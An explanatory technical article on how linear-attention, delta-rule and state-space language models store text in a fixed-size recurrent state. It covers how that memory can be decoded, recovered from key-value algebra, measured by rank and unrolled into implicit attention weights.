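# Reading and Editing What Recurrent and Fast-Weight Language Models Hold in Memory

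## How recurrent and fast-weight models store what they have read

A language model processes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and predicts what comes next. It has to store anything it uses from earlier in the text. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate entry for every earlier token. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called its recurrent state, which changes with each new token. Researchers have begun to read these states, trace outputs through them and edit them, and how well this works depends a good deal on how the model stored the text.

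### From a growing list to a single matrix

Inside each attention layer, a transformer multiplies the vector for the current token by three trained matrices, which gives three new vectors. The key is an address, the value is the content to store there, and the query is the address to read from. The layer appends the key and the value to a growing list, the KV cache. It then compares the query with every key on the list and returns a weighted average of the values:

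yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(kᵢ·qₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

The dot product k·q is large when the two vectors point the same way. The exponential and the division form the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and gives close matches most of the weight. The model goes through the whole cache again for each new token, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. But entry 4,017 of the cache belongs to token 4,017, and no later token changes it. Above the first layer, the entry also carries information from earlier in the text, because the vector that produced it does.

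The recurrent layers discussed here replace the list with a matrix, which they fill with outer products. The outer product v kᵀ of a value and a key is a table containing the product of each number in v with each number in k. Multiplying that table by a query gives (v kᵀ) q = v (k·q), which is the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. The result is exactly v if the key has length one and the query equals it, and zero if the query and key are perpendicular.

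Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how short the step is from attention to such a matrix. Take the softmax away, and the output of an attention layer becomes Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ). Moving the brackets turns this into (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) qₜ, and the sum in brackets no longer involves the query. The layer can therefore keep a running total and throw the list away:

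Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, yₜ = Sₜ qₜ

This is the simplest form of linear attention. Published versions usually pass keys and queries through a fixed function first, and early ones also divided the output by a running sum of the keys, a step that later models dropped. Irie and Gershman (2025) conclude in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that without the softmax, a list that grows with every token can do no more than the matrix can. Keeping every token helps only because the softmax can pick one entry out of thousands.

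### Correcting and forgetting

The running total has a weakness: nothing ever leaves it. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough of one current model by the developers of a program for serving such models, gives an example in which 1 and then 4 are stored under the same key, and a read returns 5. If a text says a man is in Beijing and later that he moves to Shanghai, the readout is likely to be a blend of the two cities. Values stored under different but overlapping keys also leak into each other's readouts, which is called crosstalk.

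The delta rule deals with repeated keys. Before writing, the layer reads what the matrix already returns for the new key, and it stores only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The layer computes the write strength βₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the key has length one, reading at that key after the write returns (1 − βₜ) times the old content plus βₜ times the new value. In the example, βₜ = 1 gives 4 and βₜ = 0.5 gives 2.5. Content stored under perpendicular keys does not change. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) notes that the write is one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖S kₜ − vₜ‖², so the layer in effect trains a little on each token it reads.

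The delta rule makes the matrix harder to interpret because a token's write depends on everything already in the matrix, not only on the token's key and value as it does under plain addition. A token that repeats a known association writes almost nothing, so a small change in the state is weak evidence that the model ignored the token.

DeltaNet, the layer that Schlag and colleagues built on this rule, can correct one association at a time but has no way to clear out stale material in bulk. Gated DeltaNet adds one. A decay gate αₜ between 0 and 1, again computed from the current token, shrinks the whole matrix before the correction:

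Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The decay compounds with each token, so a gate that stays at 0.999 leaves about 37% of a write after a thousand tokens, while one that stays at 0.99 leaves 0.004%. Each layer runs several copies of this mechanism in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own matrix and gate, so one can hold material for a long time while another clears quickly. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Attention Architectures* that the scalar gate has the drawback of fading everything in the head at once, including associations that the delta rule alone would have left untouched.

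Kimi Delta Attention, usually shortened to KDA, makes the forgetting finer. The layer computes a separate decay for each channel of the key, meaning each of its coordinates, and places these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix Dₜ:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ kₜ) kₜᵀ

If all the entries of Dₜ are equal, this reduces to Gated DeltaNet. With values along the rows of S and keys along the columns, Dₜ scales the columns. Everything in a column fades together, whichever token wrote it, so the gate cannot fade one fact separately unless that fact has a column to itself. In Kimi K3, the model in the walkthrough, the decay also marks position. According to SGLang, K3 has no explicit position signal. Older writes have passed through more decay and more corrections than recent ones, and the model uses this difference to track order and distance. K3 also puts a lower bound on the gate, so that a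 channel keeps at least 0.67% of its content at each step, though a single token can still erase nearly all of it.

In all of these rules βₜ does two jobs, since it sets both how much old content goes and how much new content arrives. Hatamizadeh and colleagues split it into an erase gate bₜ with one number per key channel and a write gate wₜ with one number per value channel:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ + (wₜ ⊙ vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ (bₜ ⊙ kₜ)) kₜᵀ

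Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, this version did better overall than Gated DeltaNet, KDA and two of the Mamba layers described below, most clearly when several similar keys competed in a long text. Roughly half of the literature, including this paper, writes the matrix transposed, with keys down the side and the read as Sᵀq. This only swaps the rows and columns.

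### State-space models

A second family reached nearly the same place from the theory of dynamical systems. A state-space model updates its state and reads it by

sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ, yₜ = Cₜ sₜ

where xₜ is the input, Aₜ determines what survives from the previous step, Bₜ determines how the input enters, and Cₜ determines what comes out. The correspondence with linear attention shows up if xₜ is a single coordinate of the value vector. Then Bₜ plays the part of the key and Cₜ that of the query, and stacking the states for all the value coordinates gives the matrix S. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, accordingly treat state-space layers as linear attention with forgetting. The delta-rule layers fit the template too, with an Aₜ that mixes the key channels as well as shrinking them.

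The best-known state-space layers are the three versions of Mamba. In Mamba-1, Aₜ is diagonal, so each number in the state decays at its own rate. Irie and Gershman stress that the gates depend only on the current input and perhaps the few before it, never on the state itself. This lets the whole sequence train in parallel, and it costs the layer some of the computations that an older recurrent network could carry out. Mamba-2 has a single decay for each head:

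Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

That is Gated DeltaNet without the correction. Mamba-3 keeps the scalar decay and changes the write:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + ηₜ vₜ₋₁ k̃ₜ₋₁ᵀ + ζₜ vₜ k̃ₜᵀ

The tilde marks keys that the layer has rotated by an angle that grows over the text, and ηₜ and ζₜ are weights computed from the input. Each token enters the state twice, on arrival and one step later. A variant writes several outer products per token instead of one. None of the three Mamba versions subtracts what the state already returns for a key, so old and new values under the same key add together, and only decay weakens the old ones relative to the new.

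### A state that is itself a network

A matrix is the simplest function that maps a key to a value, but other functions can too. Wang and colleagues describe memory as a function m that the layer fits as it reads, so that m(kᵢ) is close to vᵢ for the pairs seen so far. A read is then m(qₜ). If m is linear, it is one of the matrices above. In a test-time-trained memory, such as the Titans layer, m is a small neural network whose weights the layer updates by gradient steps as tokens arrive. The state still has a fixed size. But if the network has a nonlinear hidden layer, the state is no longer a sum of outer products, and the identity (v kᵀ) q = v (k·q) no longer gives a stored pair's contribution.

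### Slow weights, fast weights and where the name comes from

The matrix S is a weight matrix, since it multiplies a query just as an ordinary layer's weights multiply their input. The model rewrites S at every token, so researchers call its entries fast weights. The slow weights are the ordinary trained parameters, which stay fixed during use and are the same for every user. They include the matrices that produce keys, values, queries and gates, and researchers usually say that the slow network programs the fast one.

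The recurrent state is distinct from the residual stream, which also changes with every token. The residual stream is the vector for the current token, which each layer reads and adds to in turn. In Kimi K3 it has 7,168 numbers, from which each KDA head computes a key of 128 numbers. The recurrent state stays inside one layer and is carried from token to token. It can affect the model's output only through what that layer adds to the stream. In a slight departure from this design, K3 also keeps summaries of the stream from groups of twelve layers, which deeper layers can read directly.

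The idea predates transformers by decades. Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987, proposed networks with weights that change at two speeds, but no part of those networks learned what to write. According to Schlag and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber added this ability in 1991 and 1992 with what are now called fast weight programmers. A slow network learned by gradient descent to produce two vectors at each step, now called the key and the value, and their outer product changed the weights of a fast network.

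Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added a matrix of this sort to a recurrent network. At each step they multiplied the matrix by 0.95 and added half the outer product of the network's hidden vector with itself. They showed that reading the matrix is equivalent to attending over all the past hidden vectors, each weighted by its dot product with the current one and by its age. In their test, the network read a string such as c9k8j3f1 and then had to give the digit that followed a named letter. With 20 recurrent units, it got 1.81% of strings wrong, while an LSTM, the standard gated recurrent network of the time, got 60.81% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the matrix helped most when the ordinary state was too small to hold the pairs.

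By 2021, several groups had published "linear transformers" as a form of attention that needs less compute. That year, Schlag and colleagues proved that these are Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers, apart from the normalising division. Linear transformers could only add to their memory, and Schlag and colleagues introduced the delta rule in the same paper to fix this.

### Which models use such layers

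Recurrent layers of this kind are now common in large open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen line uses Gated DeltaNet. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* describes a layout in Qwen3-Next with three such layers for every attention layer, and *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Gated DeltaNet models from the Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 releases. Moonshot AI introduced KDA in *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team), which describes a 48-billion-parameter model. It then scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3, announced with a context window of a million tokens (Kimi, 2026). K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 KDA layers and changes only the 24 attention layers, which now look up at most 2,048 selected positions per query. He also lists GLM-5.3-Flash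 as a KDA hybrid. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers, a state-space design.

All of these are hybrids. Exact details from a long text are hard to recover from a fixed-size state, and a minority of attention layers makes up for much of this weakness. Cerruti and colleagues compared models with 350 million parameters and found that mixed stacks generally predicted text better than purely recurrent ones but trained more slowly. Anyone who inspects such a model will therefore usually find a per-token cache in some layers and a compressed state in the rest.

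### How large the state is

Qwen3.8-27B makes a convenient worked example. The model card from Qwen gives 16 repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so there are 48 recurrent layers. Each has 48 heads on the value side, and each head holds a matrix of 128 by 128. The state therefore contains

48 × 48 × 128 × 128 = 37,748,736 numbers,

leaving aside a short buffer of the last few tokens' projections. The total is the same after ten tokens as after a million. The 16 attention layers each store a key and a value for 4 heads of width 256, which adds 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 numbers to the cache with every token. After 100,000 tokens the cache holds about 3.28 billion numbers, 87 times as many as the state. The two are level at 1,152 tokens, and for shorter texts the "compressed" state is actually the bigger object. Had Qwen used attention in all 64 layers, with the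 same heads, the cache at 100,000 tokens would hold 13.1 billion numbers.

At 100,000 tokens, the compressed state averages 377 numbers per token, spread over 48 layers. Kimi K3 has similar proportions. According to SGLang, Kimi K3's state takes up 54 megabytes on each of eight GPUs, and its cache takes up 27 kilobytes per token on each, so at 100,000 tokens the cache is fifty times as large as the state.

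Each conversation's state is small, but a server needs one for every conversation in progress. Yao and colleagues found that with 70 concurrent requests, the memory set aside for Qwen3.8-27B's states exceeded the size of the model's own weights, partly because the serving program reserves spare slots. They looked for ways to store the states in fewer bits, and their results show that the fine detail matters. Rounding the state to 8 bits at every step with the simplest method cut the model's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 80.6% to 71.9%, and rounding to 4 bits cut it to 12.7%. The damage came from repeated rounding, so a single rounded copy in an archive would lose much less, but anyone who plans to restart a model from a saved state has good reason to keep it at full precision.

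A recurrent layer overwrites its state in place, so by default only the latest version remains. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can avoid reprocessing it by saving the state after that text and starting each request from there. SGLang does this in ordinary service by storing read-only checkpoints and giving each request a private copy to modify. It discards the checkpoints when it needs the space.

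### What an inspector may hold

How much such a copy reveals depends on what comes with it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the state alone is 2,304 square matrices. Someone with only these matrices can measure how full each one is or establish that two copies differ. They can't tell which direction in a matrix stands for Beijing, because interpreting the directions requires the slow weights that produced the keys.

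An inspector who has the model's weights as well as its state can compute keys for candidate words and see what the matrices return, or load the state and have the model continue from it and answer questions. But a word's key depends on the word with little or no context only in the first layer. In higher layers it also depends on all the preceding text, so a key computed for "Beijing" in isolation may not match the one the model used.

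An inspector who has a log of the inputs can replay the text through the same model, recover the state after every token, and see how each token changed it. The inspector can also check the log against the saved state. If replay does not reproduce that state, allowing for small numerical differences, either the log is incomplete or something other than the logged text has altered the memory.

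## Recovering stored key-value pairs from a memory matrix

Replay needs a log of the input. An inspector who has only the model and a saved matrix must calculate the stored values. How well that works depends mostly on what the inspector knows about the keys.

### Crosstalk between two pairs

The obvious first step is to do what the layer does and multiply the matrix by a key. If the layer stored its pairs by plain addition and every key has length one, the result is

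S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ)

The first term is the value the inspector wants, and the sum is the crosstalk from all the other pairs.

Suppose a memory matrix S stores two pairs, with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Both keys have length one, and their dot product k₁·k₂ is 0.6. Adding the outer products v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ gives S the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying S by k₁ returns (1, 0.6), and multiplying it by k₂ returns (0.6, 1), so each readout is the correct value plus 0.6 times the other value.

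Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, derived how far crosstalk turns a readout away from the true value. For additive storage of perpendicular values of length one, the cosine between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is

1 / √(1 + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ·kⱼ)²)

In the example this is 1/√1.36, or 0.86. They tested their theory on image data, not language models, but the algebra is the same for any additive matrix.

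### Solving for the values when the keys are known

An inspector who knows both keys can remove the crosstalk completely. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. Additive storage is then S = V Kᵀ, and multiplying both sides by K gives S K = V G, where G = KᵀK is the table of overlaps between the keys. If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, G has an inverse and

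V = S K G⁻¹

For two keys the calculation is short. The inspector takes the readout at k₁, subtracts 0.6 times the readout at k₂, and divides by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64:

[(1, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0.6, 1)] / 0.64 = (1, 0)

This is exactly v₁. The inspector needs every key the layer wrote, not just the interesting ones, because the formula returns (1, 0.6) again with k₁ alone.

Anyone who knows all the keys probably has the text that produced them and could replay it to get the values. The formula is still useful because it shows that crosstalk mixes the values without destroying them, as long as the keys are independent.

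### What the delta rule, decay and rounding change

Suppose the layer uses the delta rule at full strength, βₜ = 1. The first write is unchanged. Before the second write, the layer reads (0.6, 0) at k₂, so it stores the difference (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1). The matrix now has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8).

| | Additive storage | Delta rule, full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Readout at k₁ | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
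| Readout at k₂ | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| S K G⁻¹, first column | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S K G⁻¹, second column | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 1) |

The newer pair now reads back perfectly, but the older pair reads back less accurately than before. The older pair's readout weights v₁ only slightly more than v₂, at 0.64 to 0.6.

The last row of the table needs explaining. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, rewrite the delta rule as plain addition of different vectors, which they call pseudo-values:

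uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ), Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ kₜᵀ

The formula S K G⁻¹ therefore returns the pseudo-values. To get from these to the original values, the inspector also needs the order of the writes and their strengths:

vₜ = uₜ/βₜ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ uᵢ (kᵢ·kₜ)

For the second pair this gives (−0.6, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 1), as it should.

Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026) write in *Integral DeltaNet* that content removed by overwriting or decay "cannot be recovered from the recurrent state". For overwriting, this is true once a key repeats or the keys become dependent in some other way. The claim is too strong when the keys are independent. In the example, the direct readout of v₁ is badly off, but an inspector who knows both keys can still compute v₁ exactly.

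A scalar decay gate multiplies each pseudo-value by the product of all the later gates. If the gate before the second write is 0.5, the formula returns (0.5, 0) for the first pair, which has the right direction but half the right length. An inspector who knows the gates can correct this by dividing by their product. Per-channel decay, as in KDA, also changes the keys. If the first key channel fades by half after the second write, the matrix holds the second pair under (0.3, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so the inspector has to put the faded keys into K.

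In exact arithmetic, then, decay by a known amount loses no information, but computers round their numbers. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) describes a common arrangement that keeps the model's weights in a 16-bit format and the recurrent state in 32 bits. Rounding introduces a relative error of up to about six parts in a hundred million in a 32-bit number, and up to about four parts in a thousand in that 16-bit format. If the gate stays at 0.99, an old write shrinks below the rounding error of fresh entries of its original size after roughly 1,650 tokens in 32 bits, or 550 in 16 bits. After that, the inspector can't recover the write, even with the keys and gates known.

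Rounding errors in S do more damage when the keys are similar. Solving for the values can magnify an error by up to one over the smallest singular value of K, which shrinks as the keys approach linear dependence. This upper limit is 1.6 for an overlap of 0.6 and 10 for an overlap of 0.99. Keys do crowd together in trained models. Nazari and Rusch found that in a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, the keys and queries of a typical head were 529 times as strong along their strongest direction as along their weakest.

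### When the keys are unknown

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can be applied to the matrix without knowing the keys. It writes any matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by strength, but the directions it returns are always perpendicular. The stored keys were not perpendicular, so these directions can't match them all.

For the additive matrix in the example, the strongest component pairs the key direction (0.89, 0.45) with the value direction (0.71, 0.71). The second pairs (0.45, −0.89) with (0.71, −0.71). The layer stored neither pair. The strongest component's key direction lies exactly halfway between k₁ and k₂, and its value direction is an equal blend of v₁ and v₂.

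A cleverer decomposition would not fix this, because the matrix doesn't contain the answer. For any invertible matrix R,

V Kᵀ = (V R)(R⁻¹ Kᵀ)

so a different set of keys and values produces the same S. The example matrix is also the sum of (1, 0.6)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 0.8)(0, 1)ᵀ, which would be the record of two quite different tokens. In two dimensions, in fact, any two keys that point along different lines will do, and S K G⁻¹ supplies the values to go with them. This is a trap for an inspector who guesses. A wrong guess at a full set of d_k independent keys, where d_k is the number of key channels, reproduces the matrix perfectly and gives no sign that it is wrong.

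An inspector can rule out some candidate keys if the layer has written fewer than d_k independent keys. The rows of S then lie within the span of those keys. If the stored values are also independent, the rows span the same space as the keys, so any candidate outside that space can be ruled out. But a 128-channel head may have no unused dimensions left after 128 tokens, and the test then excludes nothing.

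Nazari and Rusch also proved that applying the same rotation to all the keys and queries of a DeltaNet head leaves the layer's outputs unchanged, although the matrix itself changes. Two heads could therefore have different matrices and still produce the same outputs on every text.

Having more snapshots of the state helps more than further mathematical analysis. Subtracting the state just before the second write from the state just after it leaves only v₂k₂ᵀ. Because the key has length one, this product determines v₂ and k₂ up to a shared sign. If the model has a decay gate, the inspector has to scale the earlier state by the gate before subtracting. Checkpoints saved every few thousand tokens are too far apart for this method. Learning a dictionary of the writes that a model typically makes is another way to narrow the possibilities.

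### How many pairs fit

A space with d_k dimensions has at most d_k mutually perpendicular directions, so a head can hold at most d_k pairs without crosstalk. The known-key formula also fails above d_k pairs, because the keys are then linearly dependent and G has no inverse.

Oh and colleagues consider three unit-length keys in a plane, where k₁ = k₂ + k₃. Any memory matrix S then gives S k₁ = S k₂ + S k₃, so no single matrix can return "yes" for k₂ and k₃ and "no" for k₁. They calculated that plain linear attention gets two of the three wrong, and that Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet get one wrong even with the best possible gates. They add a second matrix that accumulates a weighted history of the first and can answer all three correctly.

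Schlag and colleagues showed the limit experimentally in 2021, using small models trained only to store pairs and return one on request. With additive storage and 64-dimensional keys, errors began at about 60 pairs. When they expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began at about that many pairs. Softmax attention did better than any of these, although it had trouble converging with more than 500 pairs. In a second test, each sequence had 40 pairs but only 20 possible keys, so a key could receive several values and the model had to return the latest. Additive storage failed this test, and the delta rule did best.

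Past the limit, memory fails gradually. In *Triadic Linear Attention*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a sliding window of recent tokens, which keeps some entries exactly and drops the rest. Two random directions in d_k dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d_k, so by Zhang and colleagues' formula, the cosine between readout and true value is about 1/√(1 + (n − 1)/d_k) for n random keys. For a 128-channel head, that is 0.95 with 14 pairs, 0.71 with 128 and 0.30 with 1,280. A direct readout is therefore already degraded at loads where someone with all the keys could still solve for every value, apart from rounding error.

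Exceeding this limit requires a bigger state. Sieberling and colleagues bind each value to two keys, which turns the matrix into a three-dimensional block. In a simplified model with 16-by-16 matrices, adding a second key with 16 entries let the model store roughly 16 times as many pairs. The gain in language modelling was smaller. Quadrupling the state of a Gated DeltaNet model with about 380 million parameters raised its average score on six recall-heavy tasks from 26.2% to 31.1%, while a transformer of the same size scored 41.6%.

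### From a decoded value to words

A recovered value, whether exact or approximate, is a list of perhaps 128 numbers, and someone still has to work out what those numbers represent.

The most direct method is to run candidate words through the slow weights, collect the value vectors that the layer produces for them, and see which is closest to the readout. Direction matters more than length in this comparison, because a typical DeltaNet layer rescales its readout to a standard size before passing it on. Most of these layers also apply a short convolution, which blends each token's key, query and value with those of the few tokens before it, so the candidates have to be short phrases rather than single words. Above the first layer, keys and values also depend on the rest of the preceding text.

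The right value can still be identified from a short list when the readout contains a lot of crosstalk. In the two-pair example, the readout (1, 0.6) is a poor copy of v₁, but it still matches v₁ better than v₂. Larson (2026) tested this kind of recall in *Constant-Memory Recall* by training a small DeltaNet variant with a 64-by-64 matrix in each of its two blocks. Each sequence introduced 32 new pairs of words, and the model then had to give the partner of one word. Across three training runs, it chose correctly among the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time on average, compared with 3% for guessing. Adding meaningless filler to stretch the text to 1,798 tokens made no difference.

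This is a favourable case because more than half the weight in each key went to a fixed random vector belonging to the word, which helps to keep keys apart, and the filler added no competing pairs. A run with 48 pairs stayed at chance, but Larson gave it only a quarter of the training, so the result doesn't show where the capacity limit is. A transformer of similar size never learned the task, for reasons he could not identify, so no comparison with attention is possible.

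Larson also tried to read the stored values directly. He trained linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to examples, to turn the matrix's readouts into the vector for the correct answer. The cosine between the probes' output and the correct vector was between 0.12 and 0.17, against about 0.11 for probes fitted to shuffled answers. The same kind of probe reached 0.894 on the model's final hidden vector, just before it chooses a word. So the model had the answer, but the probes could not recover it from the matrix readouts. Larson adds that other linear readouts might succeed. Multiplying a matrix by the right query and finding nothing recognisable therefore does not show that the matrix is empty.

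### How much of the matrix trained models use

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that the rank of a linear-attention or DeltaNet state can't exceed the number of tokens so far or the width of the matrix. But rounding noise can give a matrix full rank, so researchers count only the directions whose strength is above a threshold, and they use different thresholds.

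- Nazari and Rusch add up the squared singular values (the strengths that SVD returns) and divide by the largest squared one.
- Wan and colleagues count how many directions it takes to reach 95% of the squared total.
- Sun and colleagues count every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. For a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01, the first measure gives 1.01, the second gives 1 and the third gives 128.

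This explains much of the difference between the published results. In the DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, Nazari and Rusch found that heads used 5.3% of the available rank on average, or about 7 dimensions out of 128, with individual heads between 1% and 16%. Wan and colleagues looked at 192 heads of a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and found ranks that were usually far below the maximum of 256 and varied widely between heads. Sun and colleagues, whose counting method gives much higher ranks, found that the heads of Qwen3-Next split into two groups of about equal size, one close to the maximum of 128 and the other very low. Each head stayed in the same group whether the text was encyclopedia articles, computer code or mathematics, although text that repeated in a loop lowered the ranks.

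When a few directions dominate a memory matrix, reading it with an approximate key is less reliable. Nazari and Rusch show that a small error in the query can cause a much larger relative error in the readout if the error points along a strong direction and the true query along a weak one. If a matrix uses 5.3% of its rank, the relative error grows by a factor of at least 4.3 in the worst case.

Experiments that remove the weak directions suggest that they are not just noise. Wan and colleagues cut the state of their model to an eighth of its size by keeping, on average, 32 of 256 key directions per head. Accuracy on a four-choice recall test fell from 70.5% to 56.8%. When they instead cut the state to the same size by deleting whole key channels, following a method of Nazari and Rusch, accuracy fell to 23.4%, which is no better than guessing. Both cuts also made the model worse at predicting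 ordinary text.

Nazari and Rusch removed half the key channels from the same kind of model and then retrained it briefly. On the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires finding a sentence planted in a longer text, its score fell from 81.3% to 61.9% with texts of about 4,000 tokens. The same cut to the recurrent layers of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a hybrid that also has attention layers, left its score at 100%. Nazari and Rusch suggest that the attention layers carry the exact recall. If so, the KV cache is a better first place to look for a specific detail in a hybrid than the matrices.

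Sun and colleagues removed entire heads from Qwen3-Next. Removing the low-rank heads cut the Instruct version's score on the needle test from 93.8% to 46.9%, while removing the high-rank heads cut it only to 90.6%. They suspect that the high-rank heads store everything and accumulate interference, while the low-rank heads store selected material cleanly. The Thinking version fits this explanation less well, since removing its high-rank heads cut the score from 90.6% to 62.5%. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions, so the 3-point drop would be a single question. The large drop from removing the low-rank heads is much harder to attribute to chance, and it means that the highest-rank matrices are not necessarily the ones to inspect first.

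### Whether the model stores the pairs of the text

So far, a "pair" has meant a key vector and a value vector that the layer computes at one token. An inspector cares about pairs in the text, such as a name and a phone number. These usually span several tokens, so the model has to combine the name and the number somewhere.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, looked for where models store key-value pairs. They trained small two-layer models on strings such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the correct continuation is 3. In the main experiment, each string had 32 pairs. They then replaced the first C with another symbol, which made the model answer incorrectly. Between the two layers, they copied the original string's vector back into the residual stream, one position at a time, to see where this restored the correct answer.

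In transformers and in Based, a model that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, restoring the vector at the value token, the 3, worked. By the end of the first layer, that vector already contained the information that C came before it, and the second layer looked it up. But in the widest Mamba and DeltaNet models, restoring the vector at the value token left the probability of the right answer at about 5% for Mamba and under 1% for DeltaNet. Restoring it at the final C, the query, brought the probability back to the full 90% and 85%. The first layer had therefore completed the whole lookup by the time it had processed the query.

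Arora and colleagues describe this as computing the association only at the last position. But the recurrent state must already contain enough to connect C with 3 before the query arrives, because the layer has no other source of information about the earlier text at that point, apart from the last few tokens in the convolution's buffer. Larson's results are consistent with this. When he set the first block's matrix to zero after the pairs had gone in, recall fell to chance or below, while clearing the second block's matrix made almost no difference. Arora and colleagues did show that the association is missing from the residual stream at the value token, where someone used to transformers would look for it.

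In Mamba, the short convolution in the first layer carries information about the key forward to a later token. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, that token was the next key. In the sequence C 3 F, for example, information about C reaches F. At F, the convolution can reach both C and 3, so the layer can write them to the state together. Mamba failed the task completely when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or narrowed it to one token, but two tokens were enough for it to succeed.

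This complicates the recovery methods above, because an inspector who computes the model's key vector for C and uses it to read the matrix may find little. The layer wrote the relevant entry at F, under a key that blends several tokens. Candidate keys built from whole stretches of text, with the convolution included, would work better.

The architecture does not determine the location either. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on strings with a tree structure, in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart. Most models used the same mechanism as before. But Mamba could learn this task without its convolution, and when it did, it used both layers and put the association at the value token, as a transformer does. All the models were small and trained on artificial strings, and nobody has established which arrangement a large model such as Kimi K3 uses for ordinary text.

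## Rewriting the recurrence as a table of token-to-token weights

To find which earlier tokens a transformer used for an output, a researcher can start with its attention weights. A recurrent layer never computes such weights, because it only multiplies its state by a query. But its update rule is simple enough that a researcher who has the text can calculate them afterwards. The resulting table, called an implicit attention matrix, has a row for each output and a column for each token.

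### Unrolling a state-space layer

A state-space layer updates its state by sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ and reads it by yₜ = Cₜ sₜ. If the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives

s₁ = B₁ x₁

s₂ = A₂ B₁ x₁ + B₂ x₂

s₃ = A₃ A₂ B₁ x₁ + A₃ B₂ x₂ + B₃ x₃

Multiplying the last line by C₃ turns the third output into a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ, where j runs from 1 to i and the weight of token j in output i is

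aᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

Bⱼ determines how token j enters the state, the product in brackets determines how much of it survives until step i, and Cᵢ determines how the layer reads the state at that step. Suppose the state is a single number, B and C are always 1, A₂ is 0.5 and A₃ is 0.9. The third output then gives weight 0.45 to the first token, 0.9 to the second and 1 to the third.

In Mamba-2, the weight is the dot product kⱼ·qᵢ multiplied by all the decay gates after token j. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives this form to justify using the key and query vectors to choose which parts of a long video to keep.

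### Unrolling the delta rule

In a delta-rule layer, each token also removes something from the memory. Rearranging the update makes this visible:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The bracket has the role that Aₜ has in a state-space layer, and it removes a share βₜ of whatever the memory held along kₜ. Unrolling gives

aᵢⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀ (I − βⱼ₊₁ kⱼ₊₁ kⱼ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − βᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ) qᵢ

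The easiest way to calculate this is to start at the newest token, with r equal to the query, and work backward. The weight at each token is βⱼ (kⱼ·r). The new r for the token before it is r minus that weight times kⱼ, with the result multiplied by the current token's decay gate if the layer has one.

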